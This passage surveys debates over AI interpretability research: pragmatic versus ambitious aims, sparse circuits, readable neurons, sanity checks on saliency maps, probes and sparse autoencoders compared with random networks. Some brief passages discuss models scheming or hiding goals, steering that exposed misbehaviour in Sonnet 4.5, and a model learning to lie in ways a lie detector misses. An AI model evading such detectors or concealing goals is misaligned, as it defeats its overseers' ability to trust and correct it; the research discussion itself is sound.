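An older argument for usefulness is about choosing the wrong tool. In 2015 users found that one of Google's image-recognition systems often misclassified black people as gorillas. In *EIS II*, Stephen Casper (2023) imagines two researchers who try to fix this. Alice, an expert in mechanistic interpretability, identifies neurons and weights that seem to process human and gorilla faces, and supports her hypothesis with five kinds of evidence. Editing the model as her hypothesis suggests makes it classify gorillas as humans. Bob knows nothing about neural networks. He notices that the training data contains very few black people and suggests retraining on more representative data, which mostly solves the problem.

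The lack of black people in the data was real, but Casper made up Alice, Bob and their results, so the parable illustrates a possibility and isn't evidence of how often it occurs. A commenter pointed out that Google's solution, at least as of 2018, was to stop the system from classifying anything as a gorilla. This was simpler than either researcher's approach and removed the offensive label, but it didn't explain the errors, and the system could no longer recognise gorillas.

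Bob's fix is different because he has an explanation. On Woodward's interventionist account, the lack of black people in the data explains the errors, since changing the data removes the errors. The parable is therefore a better argument against always looking for explanations in the weights than against looking for explanations at all. This is close to the view of Casper, who treats a circuit, a bias in the data and a score on a test set as interchangeable kinds of insight, to use whenever they help. He quotes Krishnan's argument that a focus on interpretability "artificially constrains the solution space" by treating one possible solution as though it were the problem.

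If the tools are interchangeable, it makes sense to judge them all by the same standard, as Marks does in requiring interpretability to beat other methods in a fair comparison. Another commenter objected that this may be too harsh on a young technology. Early electric cars were worse than petrol cars in almost every way, but people judged them separately, and they eventually became good. The analogy gives some reason for patience, but people have also been patient with technologies that never improved, so defenders of mechanistic interpretability need some evidence that their methods are getting better.

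### Judging research by the decisions it makes possible

In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Hadas Orgad and colleagues propose a standard for all interpretability research. They call research actionable if it produces insights about a model that guide actions towards goals outside interpretability. They define an action as a decision that someone would not have made without the insight. That person might be a developer choosing training data, a doctor deciding whether to trust a diagnosis, or a regulator.

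Actionability varies along two dimensions, concreteness and validation. Concreteness is how precisely the researchers specify the action. "This could inform safety research" scores low, while exact instructions for changing a model score high. Validation is how much evidence there is that the action works. A precise proposal that nobody has tried is high in concreteness but low in validation.

One of their examples shows how an idea can move along both dimensions. In 2021, Geva and colleagues proposed that certain layers of a language model work like a memory, in which patterns in the text retrieve stored information. The paper recommended no action. Other researchers later used the idea to develop methods for editing what a model has learned by changing selected weights, and showed that the methods worked.

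Orgad and colleagues acknowledge that work like the 2021 paper is valuable. They call such exploration "imperative to drive the field forward" and say that not all research has to be actionable, at least immediately. They want researchers to keep track of what their insights make possible, and to compare methods with prompting and fine-tuning as well as with each other.

The concession makes their position easier to accept, but a reviewer who scored the memory paper on both dimensions in 2021 would still have given it low marks, just like a paper that led nowhere. Actionability can show after some years which exploratory research was worth doing, but it helps much less in deciding what to fund now. People making that decision still need another way to tell which insights are promising.

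### Knowing why a fix works

In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Gao gives two reasons to aim for full understanding even though other approaches pay off sooner.

Gao thinks that understanding a network makes it much easier to find out what is going wrong in it. A programmer with a faulty program can add lines that print out values, but she learns only a little from each printout and may be misled. With a debugger, she can pause the program and inspect it directly, and she often discovers wrong assumptions she hadn't noticed. Gao compares experiments on a model's behaviour to the printouts. These experiments are least helpful when competing hypotheses imply the same behaviour, for example when a model might be scheming (hiding its real goals from its developers).

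A debugger is helpful partly because programmers wrote the program and chose names for its variables. Researchers can already inspect every activation in a neural network, but nobody has named them. The debugger analogy is a good argument for wanting a tool that shows a network's state in terms people understand, but no reason to think that anyone can build one.

Gao's other reason is that developers who know why a method makes a model behave well might foresee when it will fail. Without that understanding, they are like the many people who have fixed software by changing vaguely relevant settings until the problem went away, and who have no idea which later change will bring it back. Gao expects AGI to be very different from current models, so he thinks developers will need this kind of warning.

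The steering of Sonnet 4.5 shows why this might matter. The DeepMind team raises the possibility that the unsteered model would never have misbehaved, and that the direction the researchers subtracted also affected concepts related to misbehaviour. In that case the steering would have caused the 8 per cent instead of revealing it. The team doesn't believe this happened, but considers it important to check. A researcher who knew everything the direction affected could tell whether it had.

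A commenter on Gao's post adds that there may be a limit to what practical tools can achieve. If developers use a lie detector to decide which behaviour to reward in training, the model may learn to lie less, or to lie in ways the detector misses. The commenter thinks that developers who understood what caused the lying could correct that cause, and that their methods might also be harder for a model to evade.

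The DeepMind team agrees that AGI could be very different from today's models, and that people who expect this have more reason to favour basic science. But it doubts that anyone can predict which findings will carry over, and says that much of what interpretability researchers learn doesn't carry over well. Gao's argument holds only if some general facts about how networks work remain true when the models change. A detailed account of one model might become outdated as quickly as a trick for steering it.

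### From two dozen attention heads to a handful of parts

The DeepMind team's main complaint about ambitious research is that it is hard to tell whether it is making progress. Gao disagrees and proposes two measures. The first is whether people can describe what a network's features respond to, which they can check by replacing activations. The second is whether the circuits they find are necessary and sufficient for the behaviour, which they can check by causal scrubbing.

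Existing methods score zero on the strictest tests, and Gao takes this as a sign that there is plenty of progress left to measure as researchers move from weaker tests to stricter ones. But in his view, few people want to write a paper that explains a simple behaviour more rigorously than before, because it may look no more impressive than the older work. He thinks the field should give more credit for rigour.

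As evidence that the field is progressing, he compares two circuits. In 2022 researchers published a circuit for how GPT-2 small completes a sentence with the right name, the task that Mahale later reanalysed. It contained over two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, or more than 1,536 channels in total, and the researchers didn't try to explain the layers between the heads. Gao's team at OpenAI can now explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen attention channels and neurons.

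In an ordinary neural network, each neuron connects to every neuron in the next layer. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) describes training language models similar to GPT-2 with most of their weights forced to zero, so that each neuron had only a few dozen connections. The researchers then removed parts of the model until they had the smallest circuit that could still do a given task.

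One task was to close a string of text in the programming language Python, where a string that opens with a single quotation mark must end with a single one, and likewise for double marks. The circuit works as follows:

1. One channel records single quotation marks and another records double ones.
2. Two neurons in the first layer combine these into a signal for "there is a quotation mark here" and a signal for which type it is.
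3. Near the end of the string, an attention head uses the first signal to find the earlier mark, and copies its type to the current position.
4. The model predicts a mark of that type.

The circuit consists of two neurons, two attention channels and five of the channels that carry information between layers. It still does the task when the researchers remove the rest of the model, and the model fails when they delete the circuit's few connections.

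Someone who has followed these steps can also guess where the circuit might go wrong, which is a small case of the advance warning that Gao hopes for. The unfinished string `"it's late` opens with a double quotation mark and then has an apostrophe, which Python writes with the same character as a single quotation mark. If the apostrophe triggers the signal for a quotation mark, the attention head might copy the wrong type. A programmer who knew only that the model usually closed its strings correctly would have less reason to try that example.

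The circuits are hard to compare by numbers alone, because the 2022 researchers explained an existing model, whereas Gao's team trained new ones to be easy to explain. Gao acknowledges this, and guesses that the technique could be extended to existing models. He also says that neurons picked at random from the sparse models are much harder to understand than those in these circuits. OpenAI adds that the sparse models are inefficient to train and much smaller than the leading models, and that large parts of them remain unexplained. At a given size, forcing more weights to zero makes a model easier to interpret but less capable. Larger sparse models were both easier to interpret and more capable.

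The work shows that people can build networks with simple circuits, at least for simple tasks. It is much weaker evidence that the networks companies sell contain equally simple circuits. The DeepMind team distrusts research on tiny models because a finding may be a quirk of the model. Gao thinks the field can move from small models to larger ones. He thinks a fully interpretable GPT-1, OpenAI's first GPT model, would teach researchers a lot about how to make an interpretable GPT-2.

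### How much detail a person can hold

Even if methods keep improving, a complete explanation might be too big for anyone to understand. A commenter on Gao's post argues this by considering three possible meanings of "full understanding".

Full understanding could mean that a person can answer any question about the network. The commenter thinks this is impossible because a capable AI absorbs more of the world's detail than anyone can hold in mind. It could instead mean that, given enough time, the person can work out the answer to any question by looking up the relevant parts. But to be sure of her answer, she would have to show that nothing elsewhere in the network invalidates it, which again requires all the detail. Or she could settle for good arguments that fall short of proof. The commenter used to be more hopeful about this, but finds such arguments hard to give in practice because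 networks tend to compensate for interventions. Someone with this modest aim could just as well call the work pragmatic.

This is a strong objection to full understanding in the literal sense. Gao doesn't have a rigorous definition of it and says it might not be possible. The objection is weaker against his two reasons for pursuing it, because both also apply to partial understanding. A debugger helps a programmer who has never read most of the program, and knowing roughly why a fix works gives some warning of when it will fail.

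The objection is stronger against claims that something is absent from a network than against claims that something is present. The claim that a circuit closes strings can be true whatever the rest of the network does, but the claim that a model has no plan to deceive us is about the whole network, and someone who understands 95 per cent of it may have missed the part that contains such a plan. Support for claims of absence is among the main things people hoped to get from full understanding.

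The commenter likes most of the research that Gao describes and thinks much of it is especially likely to apply to future systems. The DeepMind team also wants some people to continue it. They disagree with Gao mostly about how many researchers should work on it and whether it helps to aim for something that may be unattainable.

### Curiosity and Galileo's telescope

Both Gao and the DeepMind team value understanding largely for what it might prevent. *In Defense of Curiosity* (Bau, 2025) argues that researchers should pursue understanding even when they can see no use for it. Bau gives the example of Venetian glassmaking. By 1600, craftsmen in Venice were grinding lenses for spectacles, and in 1608 a Dutch spectacle-maker applied for a patent on the spyglass. Galileo built his own in 1609, improved its magnification from three times to twenty, and used it to show the Venetian Senate ships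 fifty miles away. The senators saw its military value and doubled his salary. He then pointed it at the sky, where it had no military use, and discovered the moons of Jupiter.

Bau thinks that AI puts people in a similar position. For the first time, they have an example of intelligence besides their own, and they can inspect every calculation it makes. He wants them to use this chance to ask what thinking and belief are.

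The story is limited evidence about how to run a research field, because it is a single case, chosen because it succeeded, and it leaves out the curious people who found nothing. A reader also objected that Galileo's curiosity was not idle, since he had long been working on the major scientific questions of his day and hoped the telescope would help answer them. Bau agreed, and edited his text to mention the debate over whether the earth goes round the sun. With that correction, Galileo looks rather like the explorers the DeepMind team approves of, because he had an important question and a new instrument that almost nobody had yet used to investigate it. He had that instrument only because other people had been making useful things out of glass.

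A commenter on the DeepMind post argues more generally that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world, especially before they had thought of them. If they had considered only projects likely to pay off within ten years, the commenter says, they might never have started. The team had anticipated this objection and accepts that it might be right. But it answers that many researchers find curiosity-driven research the most appealing kind, so there is probably already too much of it relative to its value. The team admits that it finds the balance of research in the field hard to judge.

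According to the DeepMind team, Jack Lindsey, whose team at Anthropic did the work on Sonnet 4.5, finds objective tasks useful for checking an insight at the end but not very helpful along the way. One of his team's projects began with the question "What is the Assistant?", meaning the character that a chatbot plays. The researchers spent a month or two trying things without a definite goal, until they found a direction in the activations that seemed to correspond to this character. That let them ask practical questions, such as whether fixing the direction at a high value would make the model harder to manipulate. The DeepMind team thinks the project might have gone nowhere if it had started with a task. It also thinks this approach works for Lindsey's group because the group has unusually good judgement and early access to new models, in which there is nearly always something interesting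 to find.

Bau's priorities don't fit neatly on either side. He thinks the most important use of interpretability is to increase what humans know, so that people don't become passive as machines get smarter. His example is research by Lisa Schut and colleagues, who extracted new chess concepts from the program AlphaZero and taught them to grandmasters. Orgad and colleagues cite the same research as a model of actionability. Understanding and use didn't conflict in this case because the practical result was that the grandmasters understood chess better, although they didn't come to understand the network.

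### When the measure replaces the goal

A field that judges itself by tasks may become good only at those tasks. The DeepMind team warns about this as a case of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good guide once people optimise for it. Its example of a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions is imaginary, but the team also describes a flaw in a real experiment that it admires, the one with the model that added chocolate to recipes. The auditors received some of the documents used to create the model's hidden goal, and these were obviously suspicious. Some of the successful solutions therefore amounted to a clever search through the text, which the team doubts would work on a model whose hidden goal had arisen on its own.

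The team recommends that researchers keep comparing the task with the North Star and change the task when the two diverge. It also recommends that they test their methods on different data and ask what they would miss by looking only at one score. This seems sensible, but it relies on researchers noticing the divergence, which may require some of the understanding that the task was supposed to make unnecessary.

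The blogger yogesh thinks the problem is having two standards at all. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* describes two scoreboards, one for what researchers have learned about a model and one for how far they have improved a chosen metric. Working on a model's internals takes more effort than prompting. If a project continues only when it beats prompting on the metric, what researchers learned from it has no effect on that decision. After a few rounds of this selection, the field consists of projects that did well on the metric, and nobody separately asks whether they explained anything.

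His example is the natural-language autoencoder, which he thinks may fail both standards, since its sentences are untraceable and sometimes false. He therefore wants researchers to choose one.

The DeepMind team's approach partly avoids this trap, because projects that contribute understanding don't have to beat simpler methods. The experiment with "Wait" was such a project, and the team says it didn't matter much whether another way of comparing the models would have worked better.

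But some of what the team says supports yogesh's fear. In another project the team supervised, researchers found features that seemed to indicate whether a model could recall facts about a person or thing. Steering with these features could make the model invent an answer or respond that it didn't know. The team values this result more as evidence that sparse autoencoders are good for exploration than for what it revealed about why models make things up. More generally, the team thinks that insights about today's models are rarely useful in themselves, and that their main value for safety is to show which methods work.

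Academic researchers may face the opposite pressure. Orgad and colleagues report that journals and conferences accept interpretability papers for their novelty, without requiring any application, and that reviewers may dismiss practical demonstrations as "merely engineering". If they are right, understanding, or at least the appearance of it, still counts for more than usefulness in much of the field. Which standard prevails probably depends on who funds and judges the research.

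### Are most neurons already readable?

Much of the case for aiming at usefulness depends on full understanding being a long way off. Robert Wiblin, introducing an 80,000 Hours interview with Nanda, reported that Nanda thinks the most ambitious version of the field is probably dead. In October 2026 another well-known researcher argued that full understanding may be much closer than people think.

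Nick Cammarata, who works at the AI start-up Goodfire, published his essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* on 15 October. He had helped write *Zoom In*, one of the papers that persuaded researchers that neurons mix unrelated concepts. A standard example was a neuron in the image model InceptionV1 that responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks that both share a pointed V shape. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*, the neuron also responds to V-shaped flames and the faces of foxes, while rounded shapes push its activation the other way.

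He found a similar pattern in language models. In 2023, while at OpenAI, he had managed to interpret only 1.7 per cent of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL. With the help of modern AI tools, he now finds one main meaning for about 70 per cent of a random sample of 500, as Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports. For Qwen3-32B, a newer and larger model, he estimates that:

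- about 90 per cent of neuron poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots;
- about 7 per cent have two related jobs;
- between 2 and 4 per cent are not yet understood.

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *I Can See Everything*, quotes these estimates and warns against reading them as a jump from 1.7 to 90 per cent, because the two figures come from different models and the later one counts poles instead of whole neurons. A pole is one side of a neuron's activity, so a neuron's positive and negative activations count separately.

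The estimates also depend on what counts as a single meaning. Cammarata describes a neuron that began by detecting the letters "iy", came to detect "diy", and ended up responding to "do it yourself", which contains neither sequence. He calls this process recursive generalization, and treats the result as one neuron with a few connected meanings. Nanda thinks the essay's definition of a single meaning is too loose, and that several of its examples still mix concepts. A sample of 500 gives the 70 per cent a margin of error of about four points, so the main uncertainty is about the definition.

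People can also easily find a common thread after the fact. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown*, a sympathetic account of the essay, invents a neuron that responds to red sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit, ceramic tiles and insulin, then reveals that Italy produces all of them. The example shows that seemingly unrelated things could have a real connection, but also that a clever reader might invent one. The V shape has better support because it also fits what the neuron ignores, such as a snail's shell. Still, Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to clarify that the neuron does detect cats and cars, and that they share the V shape.

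Cammarata uses these findings to argue for studying whole networks. If neurons group related things together and don't pack in unrelated ones, researchers can study them directly, without using something like a sparse autoencoder to untangle them. Understanding one neuron then narrows down what its neighbours could be doing, as each answer in a crossword narrows down the others, so the work should get easier as it goes on. He speculates that this might be most of what interpretability needs.

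He even thinks it may be easier to understand an entire network than only the parts people care about. A researcher looking for "deception" starts with a human label, but the behaviour may consist of finer pieces that she wouldn't know to look for. His view is nearly the opposite of the DeepMind team's advice that researchers start from a problem and learn only as much about the model as they need to solve it.

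Nanda called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". His deeper objection is that readable neurons don't guarantee a complete understanding of the model. A neuron for pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when active together with a neuron for socks. GPT-2 XL has about 47 billion possible pairs of neurons, and behaviour can depend on much larger groups. Unexplained neurons add to the difficulty. If 3 per cent of poles are unexplained and a behaviour depends on 50 poles chosen at random, researchers have only about a 22 per cent chance of understanding all of them.

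Real behaviours don't depend on random sets of neurons, and Cammarata expects the surrounding neurons to help explain the mysterious ones. He also accepts that knowing what activates a neuron isn't enough. He now thinks of neurons more as gates than as detectors, and says it is better to ask what a neuron lets through and keeps out. To answer that, researchers have to study how neurons act together, which is where Nanda expects the trouble to be.

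According to a post that Mowshowitz quotes, Gao was among the interpretability researchers who thought the essay was merely "fine", though he might have been expected to welcome it more than anyone. People at OpenAI who work on other things were ecstatic. A natural next step would be to apply Gao's own test for features, replacing each neuron's activations with those that its description implies and measuring how much worse the model becomes. If the descriptions captured only each neuron's main function, the model might lose much of its ability even though 90 per cent of its neuron poles had a sensible name.

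## Whether a convincing explanation can be trusted without an outside test

A description of a neuron can sound sensible even when the neuron does something else in the network. People who judge interpretability by its usefulness tend to think researchers will keep missing such mistakes until they have to use their explanations for something. People who aim at understanding think other tests can catch these mistakes just as well. Several convincing findings have turned out to be wrong or badly supported, and how researchers discovered this is some evidence about which side is right.

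### Heat maps from random networks

Saliency maps, the heat maps that Leavitt and Morcos warned about, often start from the gradient. This measures how much the network's score for an answer such as "bird" would change if each pixel changed slightly. For a tiny network that computes

f = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂,

the gradient is (w₁, w₂). If the weights are 3 and 0, it correctly shows that only x₁ matters. If someone replaces the weights with random numbers, the gradient changes too.

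In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether maps from popular saliency methods depend on a network's learned weights. They replaced a trained image classifier's weights with random ones in 17 stages, starting near the output and working backwards until nothing the network had learned was left. Maps from Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative values while computing the gradient, barely changed at any stage. Plain gradient maps and GradCAM maps did change.

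Some methods multiply the gradient by the image itself. With these, a bird was still recognisable after several stages, although its positive and negative areas no longer matched the original map. This is because the multiplication can reproduce shapes from the image. For example, if an image shows a white digit on a black background, the background pixels are zero, so multiplying the image by any gradient, even a random one, gives a picture of the digit.

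The researchers also trained networks on images with shuffled labels. These networks memorised over 95 per cent of the training labels but did no better than chance on new images. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of each digit, as if the network's answer were well founded.

The maps that failed these tests looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that marks sharp changes in brightness without using a neural network. Someone who expects a bird's beak to matter will see its outline in the map and may assume the network relied on it.

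Passing the test is much weaker evidence than failing it. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that methods that leave the gradient unmodified produce different maps when the network's weights are randomized. But it notes that random weights may make the gradients noisier, so a map could change for reasons that have little to do with what the network had learned.

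### A dead salmon and an untrained BERT

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found places in its brain where activity predicted the emotional content of the pictures. The analysis tested many places without correcting for the number of tests. If a scan covers 10,000 places and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a false positive, about ten will seem to respond even when there is no brain activity.

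*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, from December 2025, reports a similar result with BERT, a language model. The researchers gave BERT random weights, ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it, and trained a probe to tell positive sentences from negative ones. The probe did better than chance. This can happen because a random network can still pass on some information about which words went in, and a word like "terrible" is a good clue that a sentence is negative.

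The paper's remedy is to analyse many random networks in the same way as the trained one. The chance of getting such a good score from a random network is then roughly

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well) ÷ (1 + number of random networks).

Control tasks for probes keep the network and randomise the labels, whereas this test keeps the labels and randomises the network.

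The researchers ran the test with 20 random networks. On the film reviews, a probe did better than guessing at every layer of the trained BERT, but its score was not significantly better than with random weights at any layer. For parts of speech, only BERT's middle layers passed. In a third experiment, probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of Pythia-160m, another language model, and the final layers passed. So the test can reject some findings and keep others.

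With only 20 random networks, though, the test is rather coarse. A trained network that beats all of them gets p = 1/21, or about 0.048, which only just meets the usual standard of 0.05. If a single random network does as well, p rises to 0.095. The result for film reviews is therefore a reason to doubt what the probe's accuracy showed, but it isn't good evidence that BERT learned nothing about sentiment. Its later layers did increasingly well relative to the random ones.

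The choice of random network also affects what the comparison tests. In the experiment with places, the researchers randomised most of the model but kept its trained embeddings, which already contained information about location, so they were testing what the later layers added. Randomising the embeddings too would have tested whether the whole model had learned any geography, which is an easier test to pass.

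### Readable features without any learning

Sparse autoencoders can also give readable results on random networks. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights. They sampled 100 features from each autoencoder and had a language model describe each one. They then showed the language model passages with certain words marked and asked whether those words had activated the feature.

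For the largest Pythia model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. They fell to about chance only in a control that replaced each word with a new random list of numbers every time it appeared. In the smallest models, the random versions scored worse than the trained ones.

Many of the descriptions of random networks may have been true. If a word such as "Tuesday" always enters a network as the same numbers, a feature can respond to "Tuesday" without the network having learned anything about days. An accurate description is therefore not evidence that training produced something interesting.

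Heap and colleagues could still tell trained networks from random ones by measuring how many different words activated a feature. In trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words, while in random models they mostly stayed tied to one word or a few. The researchers claim only that the usual average scores can't show whether autoencoders find anything extra in trained models.

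Anthropic's team had already compared trained and random weights in 2023, when it applied sparse autoencoders to a one-layer model. The same kind of score did distinguish the two in that case. Someone who relied on that result would have been too confident about larger models, so the comparison may need to be repeated whenever the models change.

### A chip with known workings

Testing on random networks does not help detect when a real finding has been misinterpreted. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) looked for such mistakes by applying neuroscientists' methods to the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and the Commodore 64. Their simulation recorded all 3,510 of its transistors. As "behaviours", they used the start-up of three video games: Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

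They began by removing transistors one at a time, much as a researcher might ablate neurons. Removing any of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any of another 1,560 stopped every game. Removing some of the rest stopped only one game, such as Donkey Kong. Those transistors aren't specific to that game, though the result suggests they are. They perform simple operations, such as helping to add binary numbers, and a game fails to start if it needs an operation that no longer works.

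Other methods gave a similar mixture of real patterns and poor explanations:

- Some transistors' activity closely tracked the brightness of the last pixel on the screen, but none of the five that the researchers display was directly related to it.
- A method that looks for influence between regions correctly found that the registers, which hold numbers the chip is working on, affect the accumulator, where results collect. For Pitfall, it missed the influence in the other direction.
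- A summary of all the transistors' activity contained patterns that matched the chip's clock and the signal for reading or writing memory. Both signals are important, but knowing this doesn't tell anyone how the chip computes.

An engineering student would say that the processor repeatedly fetches an instruction, decodes it and carries it out. It does this using parts such as adders, which are made of logic gates, which are made of transistors. None of the methods recovered this organisation, even with perfect data.

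A comparison with a randomly wired chip wouldn't have shown that the idea of a Donkey Kong transistor was false. The random chip presumably couldn't run any games, so the original finding would have passed that test easily. But someone who believed in such transistors could have predicted that removing one would leave every other game working, and then tested this on more games. Jonas and Kording also think they would have learned more from the removals if the chip had been repeating a single operation, because they could then have linked the damage to that operation.

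The study is a limited guide to neural networks. A processor differs from both a brain and a language model, the three start-up sequences exercised only some of its functions, and the researchers deliberately applied standard methods naively. Still, the study shows that testing methods on a system whose workings are known can expose mistakes that more data would not.

It is hard to get a language model whose algorithm is already known. Researchers don't know for certain which algorithm a normally trained model has learned. They can force a model to use a particular algorithm, but it may then no longer resemble the models they care about.

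### When several explanations pass

Méloux and colleagues found 85 perfect circuits in one small network through an exhaustive search, which isn't possible in larger networks. They therefore trained a bigger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and searched only its last few layers, where they found 3,209 working circuits. If the earlier layers contain even one working circuit, the whole network has at least 3,209. Choosing the smallest circuit didn't solve the problem in their experiments, and they doubt that one extra neuron is enough reason to reject an explanation.

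Sparse autoencoders have a similar problem. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders on the same model and data, changing only the random seed. In one test on Llama 3 8B, with about 131,000 features per autoencoder, only 30 per cent of the features were shared. They conclude that a set of features found this way is a useful way to divide up the activations, not a complete inventory of what the model really uses. Someone who saw the features from only one autoencoder, each with a plausible name, would have no reason to suspect that a different seed would produce mostly different features.

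*The Dead Salmons* tries to deal with rival explanations by treating an explanation as an estimate, like a pollster's estimate of a vote. Researchers first decide which questions about the network the explanation should answer, what form it may take, and how to score its errors. They then look for the explanation with the lowest average error:

L(e) = average, over the chosen questions, of the gap between e's answer and the network's.

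In the earlier parity example, an explanation's measured error depends on which questions the researcher asks. Suppose the network really works in two steps, and she tests both the two-step explanation and the pattern explanation. If she asks only for the output on each of the eight inputs, both have zero error. She then adds eight questions about what happens when she flips the part that is really m. The pattern explanation identifies this part as the 111 detector, so it wrongly predicts no change for the inputs 001, 010 and 100. Its error rises to 3 out of 16, while the two-step explanation's error stays at zero.

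When no available question distinguishes between the candidate explanations, the researcher should report all of them. This would be better than publishing a single circuit without saying how many others fit. Researchers could also allow only simpler explanations or ask more demanding questions, though the latter usually requires more experiments.

But the method doesn't determine which questions to ask. The paper holds that there is no single correct explanation of a network apart from someone's purposes. Once the questions, the form and the scoring are fixed, which explanation does best is an objective matter. This may not satisfy someone who wants to know what the network is really doing, because she wanted the right explanation to depend on the network rather than on her own purposes.

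The explanation with the lowest error may also be too complicated to understand. The paper cites evidence that people can mentally simulate only a handful of interacting parts, and recommends considering this limit when deciding what form explanations may take. That could mean accepting a somewhat less accurate explanation that people can use to reason. The paper itself calls fixing dead-salmon errors, which the comparison with random networks is meant to catch, "a very low bar".

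### Why wrong explanations feel right

Rozenblit and Keil's experiments on everyday objects suggest that researchers can't tell whether an explanation is good by how it feels. According to *Understanding, fast and shallow*, participants first learned to use a seven-point scale with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding. They then rated how well they understood 48 items, such as zips and can openers. Next, they wrote step-by-step explanations of how four of the items work, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's explanation, and rated their understanding again.

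People rated their own understanding lower after trying to explain the items. They overestimated their understanding of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta. Later studies found the same illusion in children and in experts.

People may trust an untested explanation partly because they mistake functional understanding for mechanistic understanding. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* discusses this confusion, and a researcher who can steer a model reliably could easily fall into it. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* adds that people may think they know things that they could easily look up or ask an AI about. Researchers who have thousands of AI-written descriptions of neurons but have checked very few might make the same mistake.

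The experiment mainly shows that people overestimate how much they can explain, not that they believe false explanations. Writing out every step exposes gaps in an explanation, but it may not help someone whose explanation is complete, detailed, and wrong.

In *Scientific Explanation and the Sense of Understanding*, Trout (2002) argues that the feeling that an explanation is right comes largely from two biases, one of which is hindsight. Before President Nixon visited China and the Soviet Union in 1972, people estimated the chances of various outcomes, such as a meeting with Mao. When researchers later asked them to recall their estimates, they tended to remember giving higher chances than they actually had to events they believed had happened. After three to six months, 84 per cent of them showed at least some of this bias. A researcher who looks at what activates a neuron and then names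 it is in a similar position, because she already knows what the name has to fit.

The other bias is overconfidence. In a study of common causes of death, people who gave odds of 100 to 1 that they were right, which implies 99 per cent confidence, were right 73 per cent of the time. Those who gave odds of between 10,000 and 1,000,000 to 1 were right 85 to 90 per cent of the time. Trout says experts show the same bias in their own fields, and that feeling certain is dangerous because it leads people to stop looking for alternatives.

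These figures show that confidence is a much weaker sign of accuracy than it seems, though the most confident answers were also the most accurate. The questions were about causes of death, so the result may not apply to scientific explanations. Trout sees no reason why explanations should be an exception, and has plenty of historical examples, such as Ptolemy's confidence that the earth was at the centre of the universe.

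De Regt replied to Trout by defending a kind of understanding that matters to knowledge. He thinks understanding is a skill. If so, a researcher can test hers by working out new cases, whether or not she feels she understands them. Trout's argument is a good reason to distrust the feeling of understanding, but a weak objection to this view. It also doesn't imply that researchers should rely on successful prediction instead. Trout thinks prediction is overrated, because investigators can identify what contributed to a plane crash, such as fatigue or bad weather, without being able to predict the next one.

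### Tests that nobody needs to profit from

Researchers found the mistakes with saliency maps, probes and autoencoders by comparing trained networks with random ones. Jonas and Kording could see what their methods missed because they knew how the chip worked, and Méloux and colleagues found rival circuits by searching for them. Researchers seem to need some check besides their own sense of insight, but it doesn't have to be a practical task, since none of these cases required one.

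Another check that takes little effort is to write down what an explanation predicts before running the experiment. In *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding*, Heck (2026) recommends this for psychology, along with stating theories as formal models. Recording the prediction guards against hindsight bias because the researcher can't later misremember what she predicted.

The best reply from those who favor practical tasks is that these checks often come late. Guided Backpropagation dates from 2014, and Adebayo and colleagues published their test four years later. Someone using its maps to fix a faulty classifier might have noticed the problem sooner.

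But it is also possible that the maps would have helped. Martin Wattenberg, a computer scientist, has reportedly mentioned researchers who used saliency maps to discover that some of their images had the labels written inside them. The report is second-hand and doesn't specify which kind of map they used, but even a map that ignored the network's weights could have led to this discovery. An edge detector would also outline any writing in the corner of a picture, and a person who noticed the writing could then check whether removing it changed the network's answers. The discovery would be valuable, but it wouldn't show that the map had correctly identified what the network relied on.

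Méloux and colleagues recount a dispute that depended on the same distinction. In 2023, Makelov and colleagues warned about methods that search a network's activations for a part that seems to play a given role. Changing that part may activate a dormant pathway that the network doesn't normally use. The output then changes as expected, but the explanation misdescribes the mechanism. Wu and colleagues replied, among other things, that such an explanation still lets people predict and control the network. That is a good answer for someone who wants to control the network, but it doesn't explain why the network behaves as it does when nobody is interfering, because a normally dormant pathway can't be the reason.

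## Whether better explanations give better results on practical tasks

Researchers can test whether explanations are useful by comparing an explanatory method with a simpler one on the same task. In 2025, several teams did this with sparse autoencoders. If an autoencoder splits a network's activations into meaningful concepts, people should be able to use those concepts to recognise a kind of text or change what the network writes. The autoencoders mostly performed worse than the simpler methods, though a 2026 study suggests that poor labels were part of the reason.

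### Probes made from readable features

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, collected 113 datasets that each ask a yes-or-no question about a text, such as whether a headline appeared on the front page. They trained ordinary probes on the activations of Gemma-2-9B, an open language model from Google, and other probes on the features that an autoencoder found in the same activations. The second set of probes used only the 16 or 128 features whose average strength differed most between the "yes" and "no" texts.

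They thought this restriction might help when the training data were poor, because a probe limited to a few meaningful concepts has fewer ways to learn accidental patterns in the data. So they also trained probes on as few as two examples, on very unequal numbers of "yes" and "no" texts, and on datasets with up to half of the labels flipped.

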